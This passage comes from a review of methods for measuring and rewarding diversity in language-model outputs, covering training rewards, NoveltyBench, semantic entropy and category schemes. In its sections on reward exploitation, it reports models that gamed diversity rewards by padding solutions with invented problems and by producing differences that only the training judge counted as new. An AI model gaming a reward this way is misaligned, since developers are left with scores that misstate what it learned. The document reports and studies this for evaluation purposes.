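Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the training mentioned earlier, in which a model learns from groups of attempts at problems with checkable answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, describe a widely used version called GRPO. Each attempt gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then compares each reward with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

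$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. This reward doesn't favour unusual solutions, so the approach that already succeeds most often gets most of the reinforcement.

DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization) adds a reward for embedding diversity. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, introduced it partly because most earlier training methods rewarded variety in tokens or words. DQO embeds a group of responses, puts their similarities in a table $L$, and maximises

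$$\sum_i r_i + \alpha \log\det(L + I),$$

along with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The determinant of $L$ is the squared volume that the response vectors span, so it is zero if any two are identical. Adding the identity matrix $I$ keeps the logarithm from becoming minus infinity, and $\alpha$ sets how much diversity counts. For four responses, the log-determinant is 1.61 if all are identical, 2.20 if there are two unrelated ideas with two responses each, and 2.77 if all four are unrelated.

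Chen and colleagues use the determinant because mean pairwise distance can reward a few distant clusters, as set P showed. They demonstrated this by training a model to recommend a city to visit and then sampling 100 recommendations. With ordinary training, 97 were for Tokyo. With mean pairwise distance as the diversity reward, 85 were for New Orleans or Asheville, and only two other cities appeared. With the determinant as the reward, eleven cities appeared, and 67 recommendations were for the top two.

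DQO's determinant reward also raised the share of GSM8K grade-school math word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved at least once in ten attempts, from 87.9% to 91.2%. Accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed, going from 76.8% to 76.3%. The ten-attempt result was similar with mpnet (90.9%) and BGE (90.4%), and the extra computing time was negligible. In a small human study of 18 prompts from four tasks, people on average rated DQO's responses as more diverse than the ordinary model's on 17 prompts and equally diverse on the other.

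These are good reasons to try an embedding reward, but they don't show that the model learned new approaches. The people in the study rated diversity in general. A competing method that uses no encoder and rewards unpredictability in individual tokens scored slightly higher than DQO on GSM8K, at 92.6% with ten attempts per problem.

The reward is also easy to exploit. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the correct final answer and diversity, the model solved the problem and then added irrelevant material. For example, after working out how many coins someone had, it started an unrelated question about powers of five. They then counted diversity only to the extent that the response resembled the prompt, but the model followed a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks with an invented one about Bobby's dog. They solved this by having a second model grade the whole response, so their GSM8K results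 depend on that model's grades as well as an answer check.

*SD-E²* (Mishra, Lukas and Lahlou, 2026) uses embeddings to count strategies directly. The model writes several strategies in one response, and the program counts a strategy as new if its similarity to every strategy already counted is at or below a threshold. Until one of the strategies reaches the right answer, the reward grows with this count and with the average distance between strategies. On GSM8K, the trained model was 5.2 points more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO, and Mishra and colleagues report an average of 9.8 semantically distinct strategies per question.

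The accuracy gain is useful, but it shrinks to 1.5 points when measured against a version that encouraged exploration without embeddings. The figure of 9.8 is probably too high to be a count of approaches. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 217 reference strategies for 80 competition problems, or about 2.7 per problem, and a grade-school problem is unlikely to have more than three times as many. A simpler explanation, suggested by Lee and colleagues' rewriting test, is that the same approach in new notation can fall below the similarity threshold and count as new.

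### How many approaches remain after training

To test whether DQO preserves different approaches, Lee and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on MATH for 100 steps. They also tested DIVER, a method from Hu and colleagues that doesn't use embeddings. One version of DIVER rewards low word overlap between solutions, and the other rewards equations that appear in no other solution.

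*Coverage* is the average number of approaches that the GPT-5.2 judge found in 16 correct solutions to a problem. Accuracy is the share of problems solved in a single attempt on OlympiadBench, a harder collection.

| Training | Coverage, 3B | Accuracy, 3B | Coverage, 7B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.302 | 15.2% | 1.956 | 19.1% |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 27.8% | 1.761 | 37.1% |
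| DQO | 1.853 | 26.5% | 1.508 | 31.9% |
| DIVER, word overlap | 1.519 | 28.2% | 1.524 | 38.4% |
| DIVER, equations | 1.884 | 29.3% | 1.573 | 39.4% |

Every kind of training raised accuracy and reduced the number of approaches. DQO kept slightly more approaches than GRPO in the 3B model (0.07 more) but clearly fewer in the 7B model (0.25 fewer). The gain in the 3B model could easily be due to chance. Over three training runs with different random seeds, coverage averaged 1.690 for DQO (spread 0.141) and 1.707 for GRPO (spread 0.091).

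The 7B result also needs caution because the training may have gone badly in general, perhaps because the default DQO settings didn't suit this model. It had the lowest accuracy of the four trained 7B models, and with 32 attempts per problem it solved slightly fewer problems than the base model. Still, the results show that an embedding reward doesn't reliably preserve approaches. We can't tell whether embedding distance rose while approaches disappeared, because Lee and colleagues tracked the rewarded score only for DIVER.

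Coverage also doesn't measure how often a model gets the right answer. It counts approaches per 16 correct solutions, so a base model's wrong attempts don't lower its score. The comparison uses 150 problems on which every version of the 3B model produced at least 16 correct solutions. On harder problems, a trained model might find a working approach where the base model finds none.

### How a score can rise as approaches disappear

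DIVER gives the clearest example of a diversity score that misleads during training. Between steps 25 and 100, the word-overlap diversity that it rewards went up. To find out why, Lee and colleagues separated pairs of solutions with the same approach from pairs with different approaches. If $s$ is the share of same-approach pairs, the average distance is

$$D = s\,d_{\text{same}} + (1 - s)\,d_{\text{different}}.$$

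The score can rise because same-approach solutions move apart, because different-approach solutions move apart, or because more pairs of solutions use different approaches. Same-approach solutions moving apart accounted for 80.6% of the increase, so the model had mostly learned to write the same approaches in more ways.

The 80.6% applies to a word-overlap reward, so it isn't a measurement of what an embedding reward does. But the formula holds for any average over pairs, including mean pairwise distance. Here is an invented example:

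| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of same-approach pairs | 60% | 70% |
| Distance between same-approach solutions | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Distance between different-approach solutions | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.124 | 0.149 |

The score rises by 20% even though fewer pairs have different approaches. Anyone with approach labels for a sample of solutions can calculate these parts of an embedding-distance score and report them beside the total.

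### Rewarding approaches with a judge

If the judge is better at recognising approaches, it could be used as the reward. Lee and colleagues tried this on the 3B model, with the cheaper open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge. The judge grouped the correct solutions to each problem by approach, and each solution in a group of $n$ received a diversity reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Eight correct solutions would earn a total of about 2.8 if they all used one approach, 4 if they split evenly between two, and 8 if each used a different one.

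The table shows coverage according to the judge used in training and according to GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training.

| Training | Qwen judge (used in training) | GPT-5.2 judge (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| GRPO | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| Judge reward | 1.657 | 1.426 |

With the judge reward, coverage fell by 18% as measured by the training judge and 38% as measured by the held-out judge. Two other reward formulas also produced fewer approaches than GRPO, as counted by GPT-5.2 (1.499 and 1.492).

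Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to produce differences that only the training judge counted as new approaches. The judges' counts support this, since GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen in the base and GRPO models but fewer in every model trained on Qwen's judgements. However, exploitation may not be the whole explanation. If the model had fully learned to exploit Qwen's judgements, Qwen's count should have risen, but it fell by about as much as in ordinary training (16%). The reward may also have been too weak to offset the usual loss of approaches.

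When a model is trained with an embedding reward, the score used in training shouldn't be the only evidence that diversity improved. We should expect a DQO model to do well on the determinant it was trained to maximise. Testing it with another encoder is a weak check because encoders tend to miss the same differences. A better check is to have people or a separate judge group some of its solutions by approach.

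### Whether more approaches help

Using more approaches helps when a model makes many attempts at a problem. Suppose each of two approaches has a 50% chance of suiting a problem, independently of the other, and an attempt succeeds exactly when its approach suits the problem. Making two attempts with each approach then solves the problem 75% of the time, compared with 50% for four attempts with one approach. Each attempt still has a 50% chance of success in both cases.

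Lee and colleagues found this kind of benefit with three small or inexpensive models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini. They gave the models written plans for different approaches, then compared equal-sized sets of solutions that covered different numbers of approaches. Sets with more approaches gave more accurate final answers, whether the answer was chosen by majority vote or by another model that picked the best solution. They were also more likely to contain at least one correct solution.

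In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on responses that solved each problem by three approaches, and another copy on responses that presented one approach in three formats. On OlympiadBench, an average of 67.6% of the first model's three solutions were correct, compared with 55.5% for the second. The results on the AIME competition were less clear. The first model's average was 2.2 percentage points higher, but it solved a slightly smaller share of the problems at least once (56.7% compared with 58.3%).

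The benefit also depends on whether the model can carry out the different approaches. On problems where Qwen3-4B could follow several approaches to the right answer, training on them gave an advantage of 11.7 points. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could do so, the advantage was 3.5 points and not statistically significant.

Proponents of diversity rewards are therefore right about the goal. Hu and colleagues, for example, found that with 32 attempts, DIVER solved 6.7 percentage points more problems on the 2025 AIME than competing methods. But a gain over many attempts doesn't prove that a model found new approaches. The gain could also come from carrying out one approach in more varied ways, since arranging the algebra differently can avoid a mistake.

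### Testing approach in other data

Researchers can check whether an encoder detects differences in approach in their own data by labelling about 80 pairs of correct solutions, half with the same approach and half with different ones. For each problem, they can count how often a different-approach pair has a larger embedding distance than a same-approach pair. If this happens only slightly more than half the time, a change in the score isn't evidence about approach. The pairs should include solutions from every model being compared, because the models may differ in how much they vary their notation.

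This kind of check is especially important outside the conditions Lee and colleagues studied. Their reinforcement-learning experiments used models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and they tested the judge reward only on the smaller one. Larger models might keep more approaches or be better at exploiting a reward. All the problems were math problems with a single correct answer. Lee and colleagues expect that fields such as scientific discovery or planning will need their own definitions of what counts as a different strategy.

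Shypula and colleagues treated two programs as having the same meaning if they gave the same outputs. That definition suits someone who wants programs that do different things, but it misses differences in strategy, because two programs can sort a list identically using different algorithms. *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* (2025) instead uses language models to group programs by algorithm, which suits someone who wants different ways of doing the same thing.

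## Counting distinct answers instead of measuring distance

A researcher who wants to know how many different answers a model gives can group the responses that count as the same answer for the purpose at hand, then count the groups, or equivalence classes. The hard part is deciding which responses count as the same. In the traffic example, A and B both propose a toll and form one group, while C and D each form a group of their own, so the four responses contain three distinct answers. This count is easier to interpret than a mean pairwise distance of 0.4.

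### NoveltyBench: would another answer help?

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different if someone who has read one would probably benefit from reading the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as the same answer.

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts that should have many good answers. The researchers wrote 100 of them, such as a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. The scoring works as follows:

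1. **Label pairs.** The researchers judged 1,100 pairs of model answers as equivalent or different.
2. **Train a classifier.** They trained the language model DeBERTa on 1,000 of these pairs to predict the label, and kept 100 pairs for testing.
3. **Group the answers.** A model answers the same prompt ten times. The first answer starts a group. The classifier compares each later answer with one random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does.
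4. **Count the groups.** The number of groups among $k$ answers is called distinct$_k$.

Suppose that of ten answers about rush-hour traffic, five propose a toll, three propose more buses, one proposes staggered school hours and one proposes cycle lanes. Distinct$_{10}$ is then 4.

A second score, utility$_k$, also takes quality into account. It assumes that a user reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability $p$, which the researchers set at 0.8:

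$$\text{utility}_k = \frac{w_1 n_1 u_1 + \dots + w_k n_k u_k}{w_1 + \dots + w_k}, \qquad w_i = p^{i-1}$$

Here $n_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ starts a new group and 0 if it belongs to an existing one, so repeats add nothing to the score. The quality of answer $i$, as rated by another model from 1 to 10, is $u_i$. The weight $w_i$ is the chance that a user reaches answer $i$, so later answers count for less. Dividing by the total weight gives ten different, perfect answers a score of 10.

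If all ten traffic answers have a quality of 8, the score is 5.3 when the four proposals come first and 3.4 when they first appear in positions 1, 4, 7 and 10. The order of independent samples is arbitrary, so it makes sense to average the score over many random orders.

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models that were current in early 2025. The models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini family all averaged fewer than three distinct answers out of ten. The very small Llama-3.2-1B averaged 6.74, compared with 2.88 for GPT-4o, but its utility was lower (2.81 compared with 3.27). Bad answers can therefore inflate a count of distinct answers, just as they can an embedding distance.

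The number of distinct answers also depends on how the researcher collects them. On the 100 hand-written prompts, three leading models gave fewer distinct answers than eight people when each answer came from a fresh conversation. When the models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one, they roughly matched the people. Other researchers can run the benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute's library of ready-made tests, which has a *NoveltyBench* page.

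### Semantic entropy: how evenly the answers are spread

Distinct$_k$ gives a proposal that appears once as much weight as one that appears five times. Semantic entropy also accounts for how many answers fall in each group. It began as a way to detect when a model is making up an answer to a factual question, where disagreement between samples is a bad sign. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) reuses it for tasks with many good answers, where disagreement may be a sign of creativity.

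The grouping relies on entailment, meaning that one text follows from another. Two answers belong to the same group if each follows from the other. If group $C_i$ has a share $P(C_i)$ of the answers, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i) \log P(C_i).$$

The traffic answers fall into groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1, so the shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The four terms are 0.347, 0.361, 0.230 and 0.230, which add up to 1.17. The exponential of 1.17 is 3.2, which is the effective number of answers. The table compares this with other ways of dividing ten answers.

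| Group sizes | Distinct answers | Semantic entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 5, 3, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.17 | 3.2 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 4 | 1.37 | 3.9 |
| ten groups of 1 | 10 | 2.30 | 10 |

The effective number equals the Vendi Score when two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same group and 0 if they are not. The two measures differ only in where the similarities come from, since the Vendi Score normally uses an encoder that gives each pair a value on a continuous scale.

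Tan and colleagues weight each answer by the average probability the model gave its tokens, instead of using plain shares. If this average were 0.5 for the five toll answers and 0.25 for the others, the toll's share would rise from 50% to 67% and the effective number would fall from 3.2 to 2.6. A paper should therefore state which version it uses.

Entailment should separate "charge a toll" from "never charge a toll", which encoders tend to place close together. But a strict test, which requires entailment in both directions, can also split answers that most people would group. It separates "charge drivers a toll" from "charge drivers a five-dollar toll" because only the second entails the other. Longer answers contain more such details, so they may look more diverse under this test, whereas many encoders make them look less diverse.

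### Does entropy agree with cosine similarity?

Tan and colleagues compared semantic entropy with average cosine similarity on three kinds of task. MacGyver asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, HypoGen asks for the reasoning that leads to a research idea, and BookMIA asks for a story that connects a given opening and ending. At each step of a solution, the model wrote ten possible next steps, and the researchers scored those ten.

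The table shows the rank correlations. They should be negative, because higher similarity means less variety.

| Model | MacGyver | HypoGen | BookMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.44 | −0.40 | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.05 | −0.34 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | −0.25 | −0.56 | −0.02 |

All twelve correlations have the expected sign, but their strength ranges from moderate to almost zero. Tan and colleagues treat the negative correlations as evidence that entropy measures diversity, and the weak ones as evidence that it measures something cosine similarity doesn't. Almost any result would support entropy under one of these two interpretations.

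The entropy scores have an upper limit, which probably explains some of the weak correlations. With ten answers the maximum is 2.30, and the models averaged 1.96 to 2.19 on MacGyver, or roughly seven to nine different answers out of ten. When nearly every answer has its own group, the scores have little room to vary, which weakens any correlation. The two versions of Qwen3 fit this explanation. Their entropy was lowest on HypoGen (about 1.7), where the correlations were strongest, and highest on BookMIA (2.19), where they were weakest. Llama doesn't fit it, because its correlation on BookMIA was weak even though its entropy was only 1.89.

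Semantic entropy and cosine similarity look more alike when they are compared with human judgements. For each of 50 MacGyver problems, three people compared solutions from three models, two models at a time, and chose the model with the broader range of ideas. Semantic entropy agreed with the majority choice at a kappa of 0.56, and cosine similarity at 0.49. The word-overlap scores reached only 0.34 to 0.37.

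Entropy's small lead is uncertain. People judged five complete solutions from each model, but the entropy was computed from the steps along a single solution. When Tan and colleagues computed it along five solutions, its kappa fell to 0.48, about the same as cosine similarity's. On this evidence, an encoder matches people's judgements about as well as grouping does, and better than counting words.

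### Sorting ideas into categories

A researcher can also define the groups before scoring. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) did this for fitness products in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* because they distrusted embeddings. Two people's ideas about eating more fruit had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, while a language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

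Their scheme has 28 categories in three dimensions: nine fitness goals, nine psychological needs and ten product forms. The researchers revised a first version generated by a language model, then used GPT-4o to assign each idea one category in each dimension. For example, a portable dumbbell set for holidays is classified as "strength", "convenience" and "traditional equipment". The researchers counted the categories used and the different three-part combinations, and computed the average number of dimensions on which two ideas differ.

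Ninety-nine people each gave ten ideas, and GPT-4o gave ten in each of 99 separate sessions for every set of instructions. In some sessions, the model played a famous fitness entrepreneur or an ordinary person. In others, it wrote ten short titles, revised them to be more different from one another, and then expanded them.

Deng and colleagues also applied two embedding measures. For "unique concepts," they linked any two ideas with a similarity above 0.80 and reported the number of linked groups as a percentage of all ideas. For "collective diversity," they measured each idea's similarity to the average embedding of the others, on a scale of 0 to 100, and subtracted it from 100.

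| Source of ideas | Category combinations | Unique concepts | Collective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain instructions | 89 | 47.8% | 6.9 |
| Title revision | 162 | 78.0% | 9.3 |
| Famous entrepreneurs | 164 | 84.5% | 7.6 |
| Ordinary people as personas | 208 | 97.9% | 8.5 |
| Ordinary personas and title revision | 264 | 100% | 10.1 |
| Human participants | 208 | 98.8% | 11.6 |

These results are good evidence for embedding scores. All three measures rank the same instructions lowest and highest for the variety of GPT-4o's ideas, even though the categories don't depend on wording and the embedding scores are calculated without them. A researcher looking for the best of these instructions would therefore have made the same choice with any of the measures. The unique-concepts measure also ranks the other three sets of instructions in the same order as the categories do, but collective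 diversity ranks title revision above both kinds of persona.

The comparison with people depends more on the measure. With the best instructions, GPT-4o produced more varied category combinations than the human participants, which is one of the paper's main findings, but people still scored higher on collective diversity. Their varied wording may have raised their score, as Deng and colleagues suspect, but they might also have had more varied ideas within each category, which the category counts don't measure.

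The size of the gap between people and plain GPT-4o also depends on the measure. Deng and colleagues repeatedly drew ten people and ten sessions, and divided the average gap by the typical spread of the scores. The result was 16.4 for collective diversity, 4.6 for unique concepts and 5.0 to 6.8 for the three category measures. So collective diversity was the only embedding measure that gave a larger gap than the category measures. This doesn't prove that it exaggerates the difference, because a score that varies little between draws gets a large result on this scale. People's raw scores were 64% higher than GPT-4o's on collective diversity and 50% higher on category combinations.

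The two measures disagree more seriously when different models are compared under plain instructions. GPT-4o covered the most combinations (89), followed by the newer GPT-5.6 Sol (68) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (63), but their order is reversed on collective diversity, with scores of 6.9, 7.6 and 8.1. Wording is most likely to distort an embedding score in comparisons like this one, because models differ in length and style as well as in ideas. The agreement above came from changing the instructions to a single model, and it may not carry over to comparisons between models.

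### Errors in grouping

Counts of distinct answers can be wrong because they depend on a model's imperfect decisions about whether two answers are the same. NoveltyBench's classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of its 100 test pairs according to the paper's main text, but 71% according to the appendix. Tan and colleagues' entailment model was right on 78.1% of 55 pairs. They chose it because it did best on those same pairs, so it may do slightly worse on new ones.

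Suppose the classifier is wrong in 21% of comparisons, at random, and groups ten answers as NoveltyBench does. Ten identical answers would form 2.1 groups on average, because some repeats would fail to match. Ten different answers would form only 5.4 groups on average, because each new answer has several chances to join a group by mistake. The average count would therefore range from 2.1 to 5.4 instead of from 1 to 10, which is little more than a third of the proper range.

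The classifier's real errors aren't random. Llama-3.2-1B's average of 6.74 is above the 5.4 that this calculation allows, so the classifier is probably more accurate when answers are obviously different. Even so, a difference between 2.5 and 3 groups is less informative than it looks.

Khoriaty and colleagues raise the related objection that a score that agrees with NoveltyBench's groups may only agree with another model, which could be wrong. They prefer to test against sets that people wrote to be varied or repetitive. On the McDiv sets of sentence completions, the best single cut-off on a Sentence-BERT score classified 89.7% correctly. That isn't directly comparable with 79%, because telling a very varied set from a set of paraphrases is easier than judging one pair of answers. But it is a reason not to assume that a trained classifier is more trustworthy than an encoder.

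Zhang and colleagues compared their classifier with BLEU and BERTScore and found that both diverged from the human labels. They don't report the same test for the cosine similarity of an ordinary sentence encoder, which would be the most relevant comparison here.

Using a large language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. GPT-4o classified only 72.7% of the entailment pairs correctly, and judges can favour whichever answer comes second. A model trained on a judge's groupings can also end up using fewer approaches than a model trained in the ordinary way.

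### What a count leaves out

Even a perfect classifier would need a definition of "same", and that definition depends on the task. Changing a character's name doesn't make a new story, but when a user asks for a name for a horse, the name is the whole answer. GPT-4o suggested "Silver Mist", "Silvermist", "Silvermist", "Luna Cascade" and "Luna Mist", which someone could reasonably count as two, three or four different names. Answers in mathematics might be grouped by approach, and book reviews by their mix of topics.

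A count also ignores how far apart the groups are. Four kinds of road toll and four unrelated traffic policies can both give a count of four. Deng and colleagues' average number of differing dimensions partly solves this, since two ideas that share a goal and a product form differ on fewer dimensions than two that share nothing. Researchers can also account for the distance between groups without a list of dimensions by computing embedding distances between them.

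Counts also depend on the number of answers, so they are comparable only between sets of the same size. A draw of five from the ten traffic answers contains 2.9 of the four proposals on average. The same applies to counts of linked groups of embeddings. In Deng and colleagues' data, 86% of GPT-4o's ideas were unique concepts in pools of 100, but 48% were in the pool of 990.

Grouping is also slower. An encoder runs once per response, while the classifier may have to compare each response with many others, and testing entailment in both directions doubles the number of comparisons. Tan and colleagues list the amount of computation among their method's limitations. A small classifier can handle a few thousand response sets, but pairwise grouping of a training collection with a million texts is infeasible.

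### Naming the differences first

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that no measure of diversity means anything until someone has said which differences matter, because similarity depends on the point of view. "Man bites dog" resembles "Dog bites man" in its grammar, but in meaning it may be closer to the Spanish for "He's crazy". No single similarity score can reflect both comparisons. A researcher who uses an encoder without choosing a point of view adopts the one in the encoder's training data.

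The remedy is to list the attributes that matter to the people affected and score every output on each one from 0 to 1. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for about 200 short love stories about a nurse, and three language models scored the stories for the nurse's gender and whether the couple was same-sex or different-sex. The average score was 0.73 for a female nurse, 0.02 for a male nurse and 0.99 for a different-sex couple. The models identified no same-sex couples. Very different plots and settings could have given the stories a high embedding distance without changing these scores.

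Rios-Sialer also turns the average scores into shares that add up to 1 and computes an effective number of attributes from them. This works when the attributes are mutually exclusive but can mislead otherwise. If every story had a female nurse and a different-sex couple, the two attributes would have equal shares and the effective number would be 2, even though all the stories would be the same in both respects. Counting combinations of attributes, as Deng and colleagues do, would give 1.

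The main objection to naming differences in advance is that a list can't include what nobody thought of. Deng and colleagues' first categories didn't cover outdoor installations or products that appeal because they are fun, and the researchers noticed the gaps only by looking at the ideas. An embedding score doesn't depend on a list, so it may respond to a kind of variety the researcher didn't expect. That makes it useful for exploring if someone then reads the responses to find out what changed.

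Whether variety is desirable at all also depends on the purpose. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota all five times it was asked for the best car to buy, while eight people named eight different cars. One person asked five times would probably have repeated the same car too. Developers and users have to decide whether the model should resemble one consistent adviser or a crowd, and they can't determine that from a diversity score.

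### Matching the measure to the purpose

For most purposes, the best choice is to count the distinct items that matter and use an embedding score as a second measure. The main exception is large collections of training data, where grouping items takes so much work that an embedding score is the practical starting point.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Number of distinct, usable ideas in a fixed number of answers | People label a sample of pairs as same or different, to measure the grouping errors |
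| Opinion surveys | Share of answers that take each position, summarised by entropy | People verify the positions, including those of answers with similar wording and opposite views |
| Mathematical solutions | Number of approaches among an equal number of correct solutions | People label pairs from every model, and any judge used as a training reward is kept out of the evaluation |
| Synthetic training data | Vendi Score or nearest-neighbour distance, plus counts of named attributes in a sample | Remove degenerate text first, then test whether a model trained on the more varied data performs better |
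| Monitoring sameness over time | Counts in fixed categories, with an embedding score from one unchanged encoder | Rule out changes in length, and look regularly for new ideas that fit no category |
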